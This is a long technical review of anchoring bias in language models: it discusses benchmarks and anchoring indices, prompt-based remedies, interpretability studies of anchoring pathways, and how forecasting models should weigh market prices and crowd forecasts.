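An irrelevant number should have no effect on an estimate, but another forecaster's prediction might be worth following. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used 62 questions from a forecasting game called Play the Future, on which earlier researchers had tested people. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on a Sunday. The control prompt gave the temperature at the same time a week earlier, which was 68°F. One treatment added that Tom, from the game, predicted 60°F, and the other added that Sally predicted 76°F. Lou and Sun put each version to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo 30 times at a sampling temperature of 0.8.

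In twelve of the questions, the anchors were predictions, which Lou and Sun treat as expert opinions. On eight of the twelve, GPT-4's average answers under the two predictions differed by at least 90% of the gap between the predictions. On two of those eight, they differed by exactly the whole gap, as they would if GPT-4 had copied the predictions. Another 42 questions used facts as anchors, such as a share's lowest and highest price in the previous week. GPT-4's answers differed by less than half of the gap on all but four of these. Its average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 in the human study.

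Some of this movement may be reasonable. Suppose a model's own estimate is $m$ and it gives a prediction $a$ the weight $w$, so that it answers $(1-w)m + wa$. Two predictions $a_H$ and $a_L$ then lead to answers that differ by $w(a_H - a_L)$, so the anchoring index is simply $w$. If the errors of the model and the forecaster are unbiased and independent, with variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$, the most accurate weight is

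$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_a^2}.$$

If Tom forecasts the weather as well as the model does, the best index is 0.5. An index of 0.9 is best only if the model's error variance is nine times Tom's. For a random number, the best index is 0. Lou and Sun compared the models' answers with one another and not with the outcomes, so they showed that GPT-4 relied heavily on the predictions but did not test whether this made its forecasts worse.

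The comparison questions in SynAnchors raise the same problem in a milder form. Their anchors were between half and twice the true value, so a model that had no information about avocado farming could reasonably have used 3.65 or 10.85 as a rough guide.

### Anchoring in a survey of thirty biases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. In one anchoring item, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service. The control prompt asks for one of 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The benchmark has 1,000 of these anchoring pairs, five for each of 200 scenarios.

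The researchers asked each question once, at a temperature of zero, and reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. Their general bias score runs from −1 to 1. It compares how far the control answer $a_1$ and the treatment answer $a_2$ are from a reference value $y$:

$$\frac{|a_1 - y| - |a_2 - y|}{\max(|a_1 - y|,\ |a_2 - y|)}.$$

When the anchor is the reference value, a model that chooses 40% without the anchor and 60% with it moves from 47 points away from the anchor to 27 points away. Its score is the 20-point reduction divided by the original distance of 47, or 0.43.

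The average anchoring score was 0.39, the fifth highest of the 30 biases. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest score at 0.67, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 0.64 and Qwen2.5 72B at 0.63. GPT-4o scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini 0.40, the reverse of their order in SynAnchors. WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05. These scores measure how much closer to the anchor an answer moved, so the 0.39 here isn't comparable to the anchoring index of 0.39 in the table above. The questions also have no correct answer that a model could have learned beforehand.

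### What the measures count as anchoring

Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that chose options at random, and its average anchoring score was 0.00. With an unsigned score, that average would have been above zero. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index because on a few questions the high anchor led to lower estimates than the low one. Suppose a model ignores both anchors in the avocado question, but the median of each group varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7. The difference between the two medians is zero on average, but its absolute value averages about 0.8, which gives an index of 0.11 without any anchoring. The error is larger for models whose answers vary more, so it probably inflates the figures for small models most. Taking absolute values also means that a question can count as anchored when the estimates moved away from the anchors.

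Relative error is even less suitable because it counts any change, whether or not it is towards the number. If a model estimates a pelican's weight at 5 kg without seeing the slot machine's 114 and at 7.5 kg after seeing it, the relative error is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the second estimate is 2.5 kg, which is further from 114. If the model picks 5 or 7.5 at random whether or not it sees the number, the average relative error is about 0.21, just above the threshold for anchoring. The significance test should exclude most such random cases, but it doesn't check the direction of the change either. A better test would compare the model's estimates after a high irrelevant number with its estimates after a low one, in otherwise identical prompts.

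Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) made no such comparison in *CBEval*. They told models that a friend had guessed there were 750 jellybeans in a hidden jar, then asked for an estimate from the options 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The models chose 800, but they might have done so without the guess, and the prompt gave no other information about the jar. To check whether the 750 mattered, Shaikh and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each word raises the probability of the answer, averaged over combinations of the other words. The 750 had the second highest value, after the option of 800. This is some evidence that the guess influenced the answer, but it comes from a single question.

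Their other test is harder to interpret. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 counted two r's in "barrier", but gave the correct answer, three, when the prompt included a friend insisting that there are four. The answer moved towards the anchor, but Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the wrong claim made the models reconsider their count, which is different from being pulled towards a number.

The number of samples can also give a false impression of certainty. A significant result from 100 human participants is evidence about other people, whereas 100 samples from a model are evidence about how the same model will answer the same prompt. In 78 of 108 control experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Lou and Sun found almost no variation across 30 runs. With so little variation, even a small shift is highly significant, and one of their p-values was about $10^{-57}$. Such a p-value doesn't show whether the anchor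 would work on another question or with other wording.

The number of questions matters more than the number of samples per question when measuring anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) averaged the ten samples in each condition and treated each question as one observation. This left only five observations for anchoring, although the whole study made 12,350 calls to seven models.

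*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports results from 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, any of which a researcher could defend. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Their anchoring indices ranged from negative values to above 1, while Vaccaro gives the typical human range as 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore select versions that show humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Because each version used only one question, chance alone would have spread the results widely, so the range overstates how much the true effect varies. But many researchers test only one wording in a paper, and readers can't tell how many others they tried. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their models, exact prompts and analysis plan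 before they collect data.

### Models from 2026

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, published such a plan before the main experiment and included models released in 2026. It used 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The index kept its sign and used logarithms, so that an equal percentage change counted equally whatever the size of the quantity:

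$$\text{AI} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}.$$

Before the main experiment, Jhang also checked how often each model already knew the answer, using 20 estimates without an anchor.

| Model | Answers already known | Index, random number | Index, "reliable source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 80% | −0.03 | 0.43 |
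| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 85% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | −0.37 |

The random numbers had almost no effect on the four 2026 configurations, but this may be due more to the questions than to the models. Huang and colleagues had looked for questions that models could not answer, yet the newest models answered most of them correctly in Jhang's check. An anchor should have little influence on a model that can already answer the question, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that resistance depends on how strongly a model favours its current answer. Jhang therefore treated the anchoring results for GPT-6.1 and Gemini as descriptive and did not test them formally. A formal test of Claude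 Sonnet 5.5 found no significant effect of random numbers.

The "reliable source" had a large effect on GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so GPT-6.1's index of 0.43 means its estimates were typically about 42% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of this. If GPT-6.1 knew 80% of the answers and followed the source only on the rest, its average index would be about 0.2 at most, unless its estimates overshot the source's numbers. So it seems to have followed the source on some questions it could have answered correctly by itself. Trusting a reliable source is sensible in general, but every number attributed to one here was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

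Jhang's main analysis used a single answer for each question and condition, which is too few to give precise results for the two older open models. With random numbers, the 95% interval for the index runs from −0.20 to 2.24 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.92 to 0.97 for gpt-oss-120b. The average of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b therefore doesn't show that it resists random numbers. Taking absolute values would have made differences this erratic look like strong anchoring.

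Questions without a known answer are a harder test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted an experiment in which legal professionals rolled dice before deciding on a sentence. The researchers gave an AI decision model called Jev a fixed shoplifting case, preceded by the sum of two dice. The average sentence implied by its answers changed with the sum. The case has no correct sentence for Jev to have memorised, so Jev could not have avoided the effect by knowing the answer, as the models in Jhang's experiment may have done.

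Kraishan also found anchoring in somewhat older models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. The effect was large (1.89 standard deviations) but was measured on only five questions.

### Prompts meant to reduce anchoring

Most of the simple remedies that researchers have tried did little to reduce anchoring. Huang and colleagues tested several on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before any remedy, 34.7% of questions counted as anchored for Llama and 40.0% for Qwen. Telling the models to think carefully raised these shares to 36.8% and 43.0%, and giving them a second chance to answer raised them to 38.4% and 48.0%. Providing relevant background knowledge raised Llama's share to 50.5% and left Qwen's at 40.0%. Such background can add a new number to the prompt,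 as did the fact that the UK has about 27.8 million households. Fine-tuning the models on conversations without anchors lowered the shares only to 33.3% and 37.0%.

The most promising method asked the model how it would judge the question without a reference value, gave it up to 128 tokens to work out its own criteria, and then asked for a new answer. The share of comparison questions counted as anchored fell from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. But with irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen. Relative error counts any change in an answer, so it is unclear whether the models followed the irrelevant numbers more or the extra text just made their answers less stable.

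Lou and Sun tried four prompts on their 12 questions with expert predictions, asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, state general principles first, ignore the prediction, or reflect on their answer and correct it. None reliably reduced the effect. Without any of these prompts, GPT-4's average answers to the Ottawa question were 12.7 degrees apart under the two predictions. With an explicit instruction to ignore the prediction, which remained in the prompt, they were 13.9 degrees apart.

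Showing both predictions worked better on some questions. GPT-4's average for Ottawa was 68.5°F with both, almost the same as the 68°F it gave with neither. On all eight questions where one prediction was above GPT-4's original answer and the other below, the new answer was close to the original. On the other four, it was still far from it. In one case, GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction and 10 with both.

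This makes the method hard to rely on, because someone who wants a forecast usually doesn't know whether the available predictions fall on both sides of the model's own estimate. A simpler explanation for the Ottawa result is that GPT-4 may have taken the midpoint of the two predictions instead of returning to its own estimate, since Tom's 60 and Sally's 76 average exactly 68. An easier way to get the model's own estimate is to ask without any predictions, as Lou and Sun did in their control prompt.

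Asking for several values didn't reliably reduce anchoring either. In Holm and colleagues' experiment with hotel prices, people who drew a histogram anchored much less than people who gave a single estimate. Jhang similarly asked models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. With the "reliable source", the anchoring index rose slightly in GPT-6.1, from 0.43 to 0.48. In Claude Sonnet 5.5 it rose from 0.49 to 0.56, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models gave all five estimates in a single reply, so the anchor preceded all of them.

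Results on whether reasoning reduces anchoring are mixed. The reasoning models in SynAnchors had the lowest anchoring indices, but they also differed from the other models in size and training. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude and GPT models and found no reliable fall in overall bias as they reasoned for longer. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering helped more. It reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, though with so few questions the result was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

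That seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions that counted as anchored. But they only observed what the model wrote, and it may mention an anchor more often when it is already relying on it. Kraishan changed the instruction and kept the questions the same, which is a better test of whether restating the number helps.

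## What makes a model resist or follow an anchor

Anchors move some models much more than others, and their effect on the same model varies by question. To find out why, researchers have studied the probabilities behind a model's answers and the connections between its internal parts. This work requires open models, because companies rarely give outsiders that kind of access to their strongest ones. The models in the three main studies have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the 2026 models that random numbers hardly affected in Jhang's experiment.

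### Certainty before the anchor

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested three Llama and three Qwen models. Each family had a base model trained only to predict text, an instruction-tuned model, and a distilled model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, a collection of anchoring experiments on people. One was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The control prompt contained only the question, and the anchored prompts began with a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79.

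Owusu and Feldman scored nine candidate answers to each question (64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79 for Gandhi) rather than having the models write their own. For each candidate, they averaged the log-probability the model gave its tokens as a continuation of the prompt, then rescaled the results to sum to one. They measured a model's certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities under the control prompt.

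They measured the anchor's effect by the total variation distance between the control and anchored distributions,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|P(y_i \mid \text{control}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchored})\bigr|.$$

This is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common. Suppose there are only four candidates for Gandhi's age, and that two models start from the same control distribution:

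| | 64 | 69 | 74 | 79 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no anchor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 72.5 |
| Model A after seeing 79 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 74.0 |
| Model B after seeing 79 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 74.0 |

For model A, the changes are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. They add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. It is also 0.2 for model B.

Across all 600 combinations of model, question and anchor, a one-standard-deviation increase in certainty went with a 0.037 smaller distance (p = .001). The reduction was 0.052 in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. Once certainty was taken into account, the accuracy of the control estimate made no detectable difference (p = .48). A confidently wrong model resisted the anchor about as well as a confidently right one. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the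 test to 99 questions.

Part of the link between certainty and resistance is arithmetic. Suppose an anchor triples the weight of its own candidate before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. If all nine candidates were equally likely, the anchor's probability rises from 11% to 27%, or 16 percentage points. If the model had put 92% on a different answer and 1% on each of the others, it rises from 1% to about 3%, or 2 percentage points. A certain model's probabilities can therefore move about an eighth as far even when the anchor multiplies the weight by the same factor. Comparing changes in log-odds would show whether anchors also have a weaker effect on the weights when the model is certain.

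The result for accuracy is less convincing, because the candidate list limits the size of a model's error. A model that gave Gandhi's nine candidate ages equal probability would have an expected value of 73, only five years below the true age of 78. It would count as more accurate than a model that put all its probability on 70, even though equal probabilities show no knowledge of the answer. Still, the result fits Jhang's finding that random numbers had little effect on models that could already answer most of the questions, since a model that can answer a question usually gives its answer a high probability.

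### Post-training and the direction of the anchor

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. With the two base models pooled, the coefficient was only −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.072 lower for the instruction-tuned models and 0.054 lower for the distilled ones, and both differences were significant. The coefficients for single models are less tidy:

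| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning made the link much stronger in Qwen but left it unchanged in Llama. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express certainty on different scales, so pooling their results hides the link. If so, one effect of post-training is to make certainty comparable between models. The distilled Qwen model is hard to compare with the others because it is based on a version specialised in mathematics.

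High anchors changed the distributions more than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. Jacowitz and Kahneman found the same asymmetry in people. Total variation distance measures how much a distribution changed, but not whether it moved towards the anchor. In the base models, the expected value moved towards the anchor on at least 92% of questions. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, it moved towards the high anchor on 86% of questions but towards the low anchor on only 50%, as expected by chance. The control prompt also had no slot-machine sentence, so some of the change may have come from adding the sentence rather than from the number in it.

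*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, used a better control, which kept the anchor sentence but replaced its number with a string of X's. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen on 100 questions. High anchors still gave larger distances than low anchors in all four models. But in the instruction-tuned Llama model, low anchors moved the expected value by 6.3% of the range of candidates and high anchors by only 2.3%, so high anchors do not always move an estimate further. Instruction tuning also made the models more sensitive to anchors overall. The average distance after a low anchor rose from 0.06 to 0.15 in Llama and from 0.20 to 0.37 in Qwen.

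Pretraining appears to shape a model's biases more than instruction tuning does. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They used three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data, but the groups were not sharply separated. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly distinct ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. These scores cover all 32 biases together, so the pattern could be different for anchoring alone.

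### Copying the anchor or shifting the estimate

The nine candidate ages for Gandhi's death include both anchors, 64 and 79. A model could therefore favour 79 because it has just read that number, without revising its estimate of how long Gandhi lived. In the example with four candidates, model A mostly adds probability to 79 itself, as a model that copied would. Model B moves probability from the low ages to 74, as a model that revised its estimate might. The distance and the expected value are the same for both models, so neither measure can distinguish copying from adjusting. Leaving the anchors off the list, or checking whether nearby ages also gain probability, would be a better test.

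A longer list of candidates makes copying easier to see. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability that models gave to every answer from 0% to 100% on questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. The prompts followed the wheel of fortune experiment. Each of the five questions had two pairs of anchors, with the anchors in each pair 55 points apart. The six models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, were small and old even for this research.

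The expected value was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons. With anchors of 10 and 65, the gap between a model's median estimates ranged from 5 to 29 points, which corresponds to anchoring indices of about 0.10 to 0.52. The index in the original experiment on people was 0.36.

Llama-2-7B seems to have copied many of the high anchors. In six of its ten comparisons, the expected value after the high anchor was within one point of the anchor itself. Its estimates after low anchors were erratic. For the share of Asian countries, its expected value was higher after an anchor of 15 (78%) than after an anchor of 70 (74%). Phi-2 hardly moved on some questions. Its estimate for South American countries was 31% after an anchor of 10 and 33% after an anchor of 65. A single explanation of anchoring is unlikely to fit both models.

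### Attributing the shift to parts of the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. The method divides the prompt into four fields: the sentence that introduces the random number, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. Each field can be present or absent, which gives 16 versions of the prompt. Let $v_i(S)$ be the log-probability of answer $i$ when only the fields in $S$ are present. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure borrowed from the theory of voting power, is

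$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S}\bigl[v_i(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v_i(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over the eight combinations of the other three fields. In words, it is the average change in log-probability from adding the anchor.

For each model and question, Valencia-Clavijo averaged this value over all 101 answers and compared the averages under the high and low anchors. In Gemma-2B, the average was usually higher with the high anchor, in one case by 2.45, a factor of 11.5 in probability. In GPT-Neo, the average was lower with the high anchor in eight of ten comparisons, even though the model's estimates rose in all ten.

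These findings can both be true, because an average over all answers does not measure the pull towards high values. Suppose an anchor raises the log-probability of "60%" by 1 and lowers that of "20%" by 1. The estimate goes up, but the two contributions average to zero. If the anchor instead made every percentage more likely by the same factor, the average would be large and the estimate would not move. Many of the 16 prompts are also fragments. When only the anchor is present, the prompt is little more than "65. 65?". The attribution therefore explains less about the cause of the shift than the shift itself does. Comparing the anchor's contribution to high answers with its contribution to low ones would be more informative.

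### Following the anchor through the network

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces the anchor's influence through the network. Each question had nine options labelled A to I, including the correct answer and both anchors, and the model had to reply with a letter. It therefore could not copy an anchor such as 79 by repeating the number, and would have to find the letter next to it.

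The researchers summarised each reply by the difference in logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor option}).$$

Anchors lowered $m$ on average in all four models. In the base Qwen model, high anchors lowered it by 2.29, which multiplies the odds of the anchor option over the correct one by about 10. In the base Llama model, they lowered it by 0.31, which multiplies those odds by about 1.4.

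Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used, could show which parts of the network are responsible. But it needs a separate run for each part, which is slow when there are many connections to test.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every part on $m$ at once. The researchers run the model with and without the anchor and record how much each activation $a$ differs. They then calculate the gradient of $m$, which says how much $m$ would respond to a small change in each activation. The estimated effect of a part is the product of the two,

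$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{anchored}} - a_{\text{control}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

If an activation rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and the gradient is −0.8, that part should lower $m$ by 0.4. A part gets a high score only if the anchor changes it and that change affects the answer. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the most reliable version of the method averages gradients at several points between the two prompts.

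Because the scores are estimates, the researchers then tested the highest-ranked connections directly. They set the top 5% to their values from the run without an anchor and all the others to their values from the run with one. Suppose $m$ is 3 without the anchor and 1 with it. If resetting the top connections brings $m$ to 2.6, those connections account for 80% of the anchor's effect.

Removing the anchor's signal from these connections eliminated most of its effect on $m$. The reduction ranged from 41% to 107%, and was above 85% in six of the eight combinations of model and anchor direction. (A reduction above 100% means that $m$ overshot its normal value.) Resetting a random 5% of connections eliminated almost none of the effect. Ranking connections also worked better than ranking whole components, so the effect does not seem to come from just a few "biased" components.

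Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathway. About two thirds of the top connections were the same, and those found with one anchor also removed much of the other's effect. Pathways carried over less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the recovered share fell from 92% with its own top connections to 29% with those of the instruction-tuned version. The most influential connections started in the early layers in Llama, consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, but in the middle and late layers in Qwen.

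Resetting the connections is not a practical remedy, because it requires a run without the anchor, and anyone who can do that can use that run's answer. The study also did not test free numerical answers, and the effect depends on the list of options. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved towards both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options but on only 2% with two options, where on average it moved away from the anchor it had just seen.

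### Which human explanations fit

The best-supported parallel between models and people is that anchors affect both more when they are uncertain. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), students drew a supposedly random number, which was always 1,930, and later estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. Some students had compared the number only with the count of local doctors, so nobody had suggested it as an answer to the later question. Among these students, the number raised estimates only for those who rated their knowledge of the subject as low.

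In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2022) varied uncertainty directly. In 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, they used larger quantities to widen the range of values people found plausible, and anchoring effects grew. This is stronger causal evidence than the correlation across questions that Owusu and Feldman found in models. But knowledge does not always protect people from anchors. In *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's.

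Paying more attention to an anchor may affect models differently from people. Wilson and colleagues gave 549 students an identification number of about 1,930 and then asked how many doctors were in the phone book. The number had a small effect on students who only had to check the colour of the ink, a larger effect on those who had to compare it with 1,920 or 1,940, and the largest effect on those who compared it with the number of doctors. In Kraishan's experiment, by contrast, making models restate the anchor reduced anchoring, although the evidence comes from only five questions.

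The idea that models start at the anchor and stop adjusting too early has little support. Owusu and Feldman compare their results to the theory that anchoring is a rational use of limited effort, but their models wrote nothing before the candidates were scored. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is, so it could not have stopped early to save effort.

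Kraishan found no reliable reduction in bias when reasoning models reasoned for longer, but the test covered a narrow range of effort. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 at the highest limit. The theory that anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment is also in doubt for people. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 participants (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*) and could not confirm that people with less time to adjust stay closer to the anchor.

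According to one theory, anchors bias what people remember. These models might similarly retrieve facts that fit the anchor, but this has not been tested. Attribution patching shows which connections carry the anchor's influence, but not whether they carry such facts or just the number.

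## Market prices, crowd forecasts and base rates shown to forecasting models

A prediction market price is an anchor that often should move a forecast. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The median forecast of a human crowd and the historical frequency of similar events are also informative. A model shown any of these numbers can err by adjusting its forecast too little as well as too much.

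### How much weight is right

The weight that a forecaster gives to a supplied number is the share of the distance towards it that the forecast moves:

$$w = \frac{\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}}{\text{supplied number} - \text{old forecast}}.$$

If a model gives an event a 40% chance, sees a market price of 70% and changes its forecast to 55%, it has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the price, so $w = 0.5$. The ratio is unreliable when the initial forecast is close to the price. A model that goes from 69% to 72% after seeing a price of 70% has a weight of 3, although it moved only 3 points.

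As with the predictions that Lou and Sun showed to GPT-4, whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the two sources are. But a model and a market often rely on the same news, so their errors may not be independent. With $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_a$ again as the typical errors of the model and the supplied number (here measured from the event's real probability), and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the formula for the best weight becomes

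$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_m^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a}.$$

If the model is typically off by 15 points and the market by 10, the best weight on the market price is 0.69 when their errors are independent and 0.80 when $\rho$ is 0.4. When $\rho$ reaches two thirds, the best weight is 1, and the model's own forecast adds nothing to the price. In all these cases the move from 40% to 55% was too small. But if the model is typically off by only 5 points, the market is still off by 10, and the errors are independent, the best weight is 0.2 and the same move was too large. So the size of a move isn't by itself evidence of bias.

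Researchers can't observe an event's true probability, so they measure forecast errors against outcomes. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the absolute errors of models and the market. This is only a rough guide to $\rho$, because an outcome that surprises everyone adds to both errors. Still, correlations this low suggest that models and the market make partly different mistakes, so combining their forecasts could be more accurate than using the market price alone.

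### Crowd medians and prices in the prompt

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models gave a range of probabilities, and the researchers used its midpoint as the forecast. They then told each model the median forecast of the human crowd and asked it to revise its own "as you deem appropriate". They also told it that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd median but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

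GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The models moved further when they had started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the revision. That doesn't show that they moved by the right amount. A model that always covered a tenth of the distance would have a perfect correlation, as would one that always covered nine tenths. A simple average of the model's forecast and the crowd median, which fixes the weight at 0.5, scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, significantly better than the models' own revisions. (The tests treated three runs on each question as separate observations, so they overstate the certainty.)

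The crowd median also made the models more certain. When it fell within a model's range, GPT-4's average range narrowed from 17.8 to 14.2 points, and Claude 2's from 11.7 to 8.3. Some narrowing is reasonable when a second source agrees, but nobody can check whether the new width was right because a range of probabilities has no observable true value.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no measurable gain from adding the current human forecast to the prompt. But it measured whether models revised their forecasts in the right direction, and seeing the current human forecast may make a model's forecast more accurate without showing which way to revise it.

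Market prices have a clearer effect. For 100 events from their benchmark, Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues gave models news, market data, both or neither. With market data alone, forecasts were almost as accurate on average as with both, though adding news made accuracy less variable. The models mostly followed the market but were more cautious when prices were near 0% or 100%, giving less extreme forecasts. How cautious they appear depends on the scale. A model that moves from 50% to 90% after seeing a price of 99% has moved 82% of the way to that price in percentage points, but only 48% in log-odds.

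This caution may not be a mistake. Yang and colleagues show it for events that happened, where any forecast below the market price looks too low in hindsight. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market, with a calibration error of 0.042 compared with 0.069.

### Asking the model to evaluate the price

How a prompt presents a market price also matters. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied "mention markets" on the exchange Kalshi, where people bet on whether a company will use a certain word in its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items, and asked for forecasts on 856 contracts a week before the calls. One prompt listed the market probability as just another piece of context, while another told the model to treat it as a baseline and to evaluate and update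 it using the text.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no text or price | 0.2635 | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.1, transcript and news | 0.1991 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.1, text plus price as context | 0.1674 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.1, text plus price as baseline | 0.1470 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 | 0.065 |
| 70% market price, 30% baseline forecast | 0.1392 | 0.067 |

Presenting the same number as a baseline made the forecasts much more accurate. Even so, GPT-5.1's forecasts when given a transcript, the news and the price were less accurate than the price alone, but better calibrated.

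Only the mixture beat the market, and by just 0.001. Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for this difference, and the 856 contracts came from only 70 earnings calls, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The market price also has more than a 70% weight in the mixture, because the model had already used the price in its own forecast. If GPT-5.1 gave the price a weight of 0.5, the total weight on it was $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$.

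Kim and colleagues argue that the model helps most when the market is unsure. The price and the baseline forecast were on opposite sides of 50% on 70 contracts. Of these, the model was closer to the outcome on 22 of the 38 where the market put the probability between 50% and 70%, which is not clearly better than chance, and on only 1 of the 14 where the market was above 70%. These results are stronger evidence that models should defer to a confident market than that they improve on an unsure one, though *TimeSeek* also found models most competitive when prices were near 50%.

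### How the best weight differs between benchmarks

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, estimated the best weights directly. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several agents that search the news, and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. For each question $i$, let $m_i$ be the system's forecast, $a_i$ the market price and $o_i$ the outcome. The researchers chose the weight between 0 and 1 that minimises the Brier score of the combination,

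$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(o_i - (1-w)\,m_i - w\,a_i\bigr)^2.$$

They did this on the market questions in ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and on MarketLiquid, their own set of heavily traded markets. To score the combination fairly, they fitted the weight for each question using only the other questions.

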